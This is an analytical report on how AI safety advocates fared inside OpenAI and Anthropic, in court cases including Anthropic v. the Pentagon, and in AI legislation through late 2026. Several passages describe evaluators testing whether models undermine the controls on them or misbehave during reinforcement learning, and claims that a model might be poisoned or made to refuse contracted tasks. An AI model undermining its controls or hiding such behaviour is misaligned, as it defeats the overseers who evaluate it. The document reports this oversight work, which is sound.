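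People with ties to effective altruism had sat on OpenAI's board for six years with little outside complaint. Investors, executives and staff turned against them within days after they used their power. This was a backlash against access, and it succeeded in removing both directors with ties to the movement. It was also an elite backlash, since no political party took it up at the time and few voters knew who the directors were.

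### The safety teams leave OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across the company, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

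Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left that April. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this put his shares at risk. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. That summer, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the company's staff working on long-term AI risks had left. In October, Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, also left, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

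These people lost an internal contest over resources. Research leads could choose experiments, but executives decided how many chips were available for them. OpenAI is also a poor example of growing infiltration, because much of the group was leaving two years before officials began to attack effective altruism.

OpenAI kept some formal checks. In September 2024 it gave a board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the authority to delay a model's release on safety grounds. Hindustan Times carried The Economist's report that OpenAI scrapped a release on 28 September 2026 because the model appeared too dangerous in testing. Safety staff may have prompted that decision, but so might lawyers, or executives mindful of that summer's hacking incidents.

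### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Bankman-Fried led the next round, in 2022. People close to effective altruism, or to its concerns about AI, supplied much of the early money. Later investors, including Amazon and Google, put in far more.

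Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors may weigh its public mission against profit. In 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees do not approve models or set budgets, but they own a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority.

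Four of the first five trustees had links to the effective altruism movement or its funders: Matheny, Paul Christiano, Zachary Robinson (now head of the Centre for Effective Altruism) and Neil Buddy Shah (a former managing director of GiveWell). They and their successors chose technology entrepreneurs as directors, appointing Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the trust would fare in a crisis like OpenAI's, when investors and staff opposed the people with formal power.

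Anthropic's leaders say that effective altruism does not define the company. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Some effective altruists found this evasive, since her husband co-founded GiveWell and her brother Dario was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of one's income. But people can keep that pledge without taking instructions from a movement, and old ties are weak evidence of who decides what Anthropic does now. The founders' own authority matters more. When the company refused some military uses of its models, Dario Amodei did not need a trustee or outside group to give him the power to do so.

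### The warnings of summer 2026

Employees of AI companies were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that summer asking for slower AI development. Signing such a letter can embarrass an employer but does not oblige it to act.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", KBIA reports. As a researcher he had no say over either company's strategy, and he reached far more people by leaving than he could have by staying. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that AI may well kill everyone, collected accounts of the weeks that followed. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came by with urgent questions. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer on a Google DeepMind team designing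 faster AI chips, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, supported his call to slow down, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

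KBIA writes that Coxon's claims prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown, and critics soon alleged that the warnings were coordinated. But Amodei had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he was already calling for mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Coxon may have affected when Amodei wrote the September essay, but he had proposed much of its programme before the resignation.

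### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, began with much less access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. By 2025, according to METR's account at the time, it could review one of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the next step as "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague.

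METR's evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or, as a rule, the models' architecture, because METR staff may also work with competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

Few outsiders work with Anthropic on the terms METR has. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. In the bottom tier, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

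Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that banks get large teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot read everything an AI company produces. METR can also only publish its findings, while bank examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change.

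Anthropic had kept its promise on access by December. METR's critical publications of early November came from a separate review, so it is still unknown whether Anthropic will tolerate an embarrassing report from the embedded team.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest account of the work. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.

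| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad, with listed exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Pre-approved employees; others only after OpenAI is told |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories | No veto over unfavourable findings; redaction of confidential information |
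| Use of what employees say | As for other findings | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The other three have different terms. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

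Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He relays a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work. The company said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

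Altman promised "employee-like access", which someone who may speak only to approved staff does not have. OpenAI had therefore not kept that promise by December, though it had let in serious outside researchers when no law required it to. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects OpenAI of retreating to the weaker promise.

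Trump and six technology companies signed that accord on 29 September, two weeks after his officials began denouncing effective altruism. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Right-wing accounts on X had been tracing METR's funding for weeks, yet METR's access grew in October and November under the accord, which Trump had promoted. Officials' willingness to make this agreement suggests that their main objection was not to safety advocates working inside companies.

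### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

UA.News reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, but does not list Microsoft. The accord lets a company choose an ordinary auditor instead of a safety organisation. The October and November reports of evaluators moving into company offices concern only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Safety advocates have held other posts at these companies. Shane Legg has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since before he co-founded Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, partly so that a separate body could oversee powerful AI, but Google turned them down in 2021. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a salary of one dollar, though advisers have no power to stop a release. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, ridicules the fear that AI could cause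 human extinction. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, has led Microsoft's AI division since 2024. He has written about containing AI but did not come from a safety organisation.

Anthropic has the most safety advocates in powerful posts and has drawn the most official hostility. This fits the idea that backlash grows with access, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses may also explain the hostility. Google DeepMind also employs many effective altruists and supported a slowdown, yet Trump's allies made Anthropic's Amodei the face of "doomerism". This suggests that public conflict mattered more than the number of safety advocates a company employed.

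### Restraint or credibility

Safety advocates who join AI companies say they can make dangerous technology safer from within. Their critics, many of whom also worry about extinction, reply that the advocates mainly make the companies look responsible. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected to an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that others would build powerful AI regardless. Mowshowitz read this argument as a commitment to keep racing.

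The critics' best numbers come from METR's review of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate is fragile, since it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so development continued around the time of Amodei's essay.

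Amodei's safety credentials did not make Anthropic slow down. This did not break a promise, because he had asked for a slowdown across the industry and had not offered to stop alone. The company said that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful competitors, but that argument would justify continuing at almost any speed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up could help competitors go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the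 public dependent on METR's word.

Yet METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which an organisation that existed to flatter the company would not have done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

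The treatment of ordinary employees also counts against the view that AI companies' warnings about extinction are purely marketing. Mowshowitz observes that interviews with AI company staff about extinction come mostly from people who have left, because current staff face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company that wanted to profit from frightening talk would encourage it. But a company could want credit for its own carefully worded warnings while keeping its staff's blunter ones out of the news. Karl Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues from his work with whistleblowers that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of relying on self-regulation.

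The strongest evidence that evaluators restrain AI companies concerns disclosure. Evaluators have made public a dispute over Anthropic's own threshold that outsiders could not otherwise have known about. There is much less evidence that they have changed what a company builds or when. McCandlish promised new safety measures and an analysis of how Anthropic measured up to its safety policy. Even if the measures are strict, METR's criticism will be only one possible cause, because McCandlish says Anthropic already expected progress to keep accelerating when it arranged the review.

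## Court records

METR can read only what Anthropic and OpenAI agree to show it, but a party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to make an opponent produce documents. Its lawyers can also question the opponent's executives under oath. Since 2024 safety advocates have gone to court over decisions they could not stop from inside a company or agency. OpenAI has also used a lawsuit to demand documents from some of these advocates.

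### Ways into a court

The judicial equivalent of a Horizon fellow would be a law clerk, who researches cases and drafts opinions for a judge. Some courts also appoint outside specialists to advise them on technical questions. An advocate in either role would have institutional access, and an advocate who became a judge would have far more. Case files rarely name the clerks who worked on an opinion, so they are a poor source of evidence for this kind of access.

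People can also take part in a case without holding a post at the court. A party sues or defends, and a party that sues must usually show that the other side has harmed it. An expert witness gives an opinion under oath, and the opposing lawyers can cross-examine the witness. An amicus brief (from the Latin for "friend of the court") contains written arguments to the judge from someone who is not a party. The judge may refuse the brief, or accept it and ignore it, so the person who files it has less access than a party or a witness.

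### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had manipulated him into funding a charity and then turned it towards profit. The suit mattered to safety groups because they feared that OpenAI's planned restructuring would weaken the non-profit board's duty to its mission.

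Encode, a youth-led non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, asked in December 2024 to file an amicus brief. Musk had requested a preliminary injunction, which would keep things as they were until a trial. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of his request that would block OpenAI's restructuring. In its press release, Encode (2024) argued that the change would undermine OpenAI's commitment to put public safety first, and announced Geoffrey Hinton's support. Microsoft filed an opposition to Encode, according to Law360's list of documents in the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief, but in March 2025 she refused the injunction. There is no sign that Encode influenced her decision.

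Twelve former OpenAI employees had less success with the brief they proposed in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the filing included an allegation that OpenAI's charter and mission had been a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public. OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain. It added that its for-profit arm would take the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", hinting that they had a rival's interests in mind. Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief because she did not find it helpful for the order she was then writing. The former employees knew OpenAI from the inside, unlike Encode, so the difference in outcome was probably due to timing. Encode submitted its brief while the judge was still considering the injunction, and the former employees submitted theirs after she had refused it.

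On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026), which was the question Encode and the former employees had gone to court over.

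### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A subpoena orders someone to produce documents or testify. In American federal cases a party's lawyer can issue one without asking the judge first, and the recipient can ask the judge to narrow or cancel it. OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to send subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it.

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. One was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin himself, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Tyler Johnston, who founded another advocacy group, the Midas Project, received a nearly identical demand. OpenAI wanted all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder. The San Francisco Foundation also received a subpoena,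 after leading a petition that asked California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were routine and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. The suspicion had some basis in Encode's case, since Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. But OpenAI could have asked who funded a group without demanding its messages to reporters and legislators. Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

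Calvin accused OpenAI of legal intimidation. He had worked on SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI, and received his subpoenas while the legislature was considering it. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz accused the company of treating everyone who had ever displeased it as part of one vast conspiracy.

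A judge objected to the breadth of OpenAI's demands. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article from The Verge, reports that the judge had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire it. But in August 2025 the judge said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery". The remark does not show whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Johnston did not hand over everything, at least at first, but the subpoena still hurt his organisation. Every insurer he approached refused him legal cover, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

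The San Francisco Foundation, a general charity with no special interest in extinction risk, also received a subpoena. Like Encode, it had tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Opposition to the restructuring therefore explains the choice of targets better than membership of the safety movement does. None of these groups held a position inside OpenAI that the company could have resented.

### Anthropic's two limits

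US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department made a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how this relationship broke down, based mostly on undisputed facts.

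Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

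By then both sides were also arguing in public. Hegseth issued a memorandum on 9 January 2026 requiring an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the same theme in a New York Times interview in February. The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

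Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both indispensable and a danger to national security.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", attacking the movement by name more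 than six months before the Pentagon's posts of September 2026.

Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two courts and two laws

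On 9 March Anthropic filed two cases, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
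| Government actions at issue | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

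#### San Francisco

To prove unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government's lawyers argued that refusing a contract term is not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had also taken part in a public debate about military AI, and that the government did not dispute the deterrent effect. She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive, citing the two posts and a four-page memorandum by Michael, which was the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

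The government also failed to show that it would have acted anyway. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, and Hegseth first threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. The government's lawyers told the court that the Pentagon feared tampering with future models regardless of its contractual rights. Lin concluded that signing alone would not have spared Anthropic the sanctions.

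She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. A hearing might have prevented a basic mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the company cannot change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers later dropped that warning and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a new version of the model.

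Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers. Part of the judgment did not apply to some agencies because they had taken only interim steps or none. Lin left the Pentagon free to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

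#### Washington

The appeal judges gave more weight to the military's judgment from the start. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion, though the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts their four-page order with Lin's 43-page ruling in March. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. According to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), Anthropic filed a second petition challenging the reaffirmation, and the court joined the two petitions.

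Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority upheld the exclusion in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the company's actions mattered under this law, not its motives. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

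The two courts also looked at different kinds of restriction. Lin stressed that Anthropic's two limits existed only on paper and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the Pentagon, says the appeal record describes refusals involving threat assessments and classified documents. Lin considered a similar complaint from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

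The courts' disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for its advocacy, PJ Media reports. The majority was reviewing a narrower measure, which may explain some of the difference, since keeping a supplier out of military systems is closer to an ordinary buying decision than a government-wide ban is. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. President George H. W. Bush nominated her and Trump nominated the two judges in the majority, so the panel did not divide along party lines.

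Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary with a list of filings, described it as ongoing in mid-November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the ruling from Washington. The September decision left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but did not revive Trump's ban on its use in the rest of the government, which Lin had found unlawful.

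### Punishment or a contract dispute

The government's best evidence that the dispute was about a contract is that agencies kept buying Claude during the years Amodei campaigned for AI safety, and the sanctions came only after he refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon also had a practical concern, because a commander cannot plan around software that may refuse a lawful order. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

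Thayer's argument is a good reason to change suppliers. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a rarely invoked security law. A commander's need for reliable software also doesn't explain why the Treasury or the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for work unrelated to the military.

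The government's later behaviour also makes it hard to believe officials considered Anthropic a saboteur. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract. In April, White House officials held talks with the company about using Mythos, its newest model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

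Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) notes that a company that refuses to take part in something it finds wrong is not necessarily speaking, so punishing the refusal does not automatically violate the First Amendment. But the post treats Trump's and Hegseth's insults as near-admissions that what Anthropic expressed was part of what annoyed them. A contract dispute seems to have started the conflict, and officials then punished Anthropic for arguing its side in public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is a serious objection to the claim that they punished it for speaking, though the ruling concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain.

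Hegseth said that Anthropic's "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael objected that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Both complaints were about access that Anthropic had as a supplier. Another supplier that insisted on the same limits might have angered them too, whatever its staff thought about extinction. Hegseth did not mention extinction or slower AI development in his February post. He had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns, and OpenAI, which also employed safety researchers, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

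The briefs in the Washington case came from well beyond the safety movement. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one brief in the list of filings, from Thayer, supported the Pentagon. The range of supporters suggests that many saw the case as one about the limits of government power, though organisations that file briefs are not a sample of public opinion.

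### Sworn evidence and its gaps

Court records establish who knew what, and when, better than press reports do. On 17 March Michael declared to the San Francisco court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later he filed another declaration without that claim. A journalist might have learned of the change, but the lawsuit put both versions on file under Michael's name. Lin also saw from the documents' dates that the Pentagon had written nearly all of its justification after Hegseth ordered the designation. By contrast, the only evidence of a motive for Collin Burns's removal from CAISI comes from anonymous sources in a newspaper.

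The account of the 24 February meeting rests on the memory of one person, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The government chose not to contest it. Other episodes remain unclear. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not establish whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the operation was wrong, though Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

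The press sometimes published documents more revealing than the court records. The Information, a technology news site, published a 27 February memo in which Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation, and for holding to its two limits. The memo is direct evidence of what Amodei believed, and it connects the dispute to the company's wider politics. Lin noted that nothing suggested officials knew of the memo when they made the designation, so it could not explain their decision.

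Judges also answer only the questions a claim requires. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the sanctions. She did not try to separate Hegseth's dislike of effective altruism from his anger at a supplier that had publicly refused him, which the claim did not require.

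## Laws and executive orders as a test of influence

Legislation is a better measure of influence than lawsuits, because advocates usually publish what they want before lawmakers decide, and anyone can compare the request with the result. By early December 2026, AI safety organisations had won disclosure rules in a few states but had failed to win most of their stronger demands. Congress had passed none of the main federal bills on the safety of advanced AI.

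| What safety advocates wanted | Result | Who else wanted it | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight of the most powerful models | Biden ordered developers to report to the government in 2023; Trump revoked the order in 2025 | National security officials | Republican leaders, some technology trade groups |
| Safety duties and liability for serious harm in California (SB 1047) | The governor vetoed it in 2024 | Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, several Democrats in Congress |
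| Published safety plans and incident reports in California (SB 53) | Law since 2025 | Anthropic, the governor's expert panel | Technology trade groups |
| Similar laws in other states | New York passed a weakened RAISE Act and Illinois followed with SB 315; Utah's HB 286 failed | State legislators of both parties | Trade groups and investors; the White House in Utah |
| Freedom for states to regulate AI | The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025; Trump then turned to executive action | Unions, consumer groups, child safety groups | The White House, technology trade groups |
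| Mandatory audits of the largest developers | Part of the FRONTIER Act, which has not passed | Some large developers, legislators of both parties | House leaders and Trump resisted new rules |
| A ban on superintelligence | Part of a bill that has not passed | Left-wing members of Congress | Trump |

### Biden's order and RAND's part in it

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. One section required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and to share the results of its safety tests. The order was long and also covered civil rights, jobs and immigration.

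That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the reporting rules, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. On the recording, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff that national security agencies were deeply concerned about catastrophic risk from AI and had asked RAND for several analyses.

This is unusually direct evidence that people close to effective altruism helped shape a federal rule. It is weaker evidence that the rule would not have existed without them, because by Matheny's account the agencies were already worried when they asked. The order also stopped well short of the licensing plan that RAND's Jeff Alstott had sent to congressional staff in April. RAND probably influenced the details more than the decision to act. One of those details, the threshold of 10^26 operations, later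 reappeared in California's bills and in the main House bill of 2026.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to do so, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform did not mention RAND or effective altruism, although Politico's story had been public for seven months by then.

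### California's veto and second attempt

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had three sponsors, as Californians call outside groups that help write and promote a bill. They were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that works on economic policy. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

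Critics said Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a conflict of interest because he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from a law requiring audits. The complaint was fair while he held his stake, and he was right to give it up in July 2024. But it concerned private profit, and he held no public post that he could have abused.

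Lawmakers weakened the bill in August to meet some of Anthropic's objections. They dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out large models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The sponsors had enough influence to get a strict bill through both houses but could not prevent the veto.

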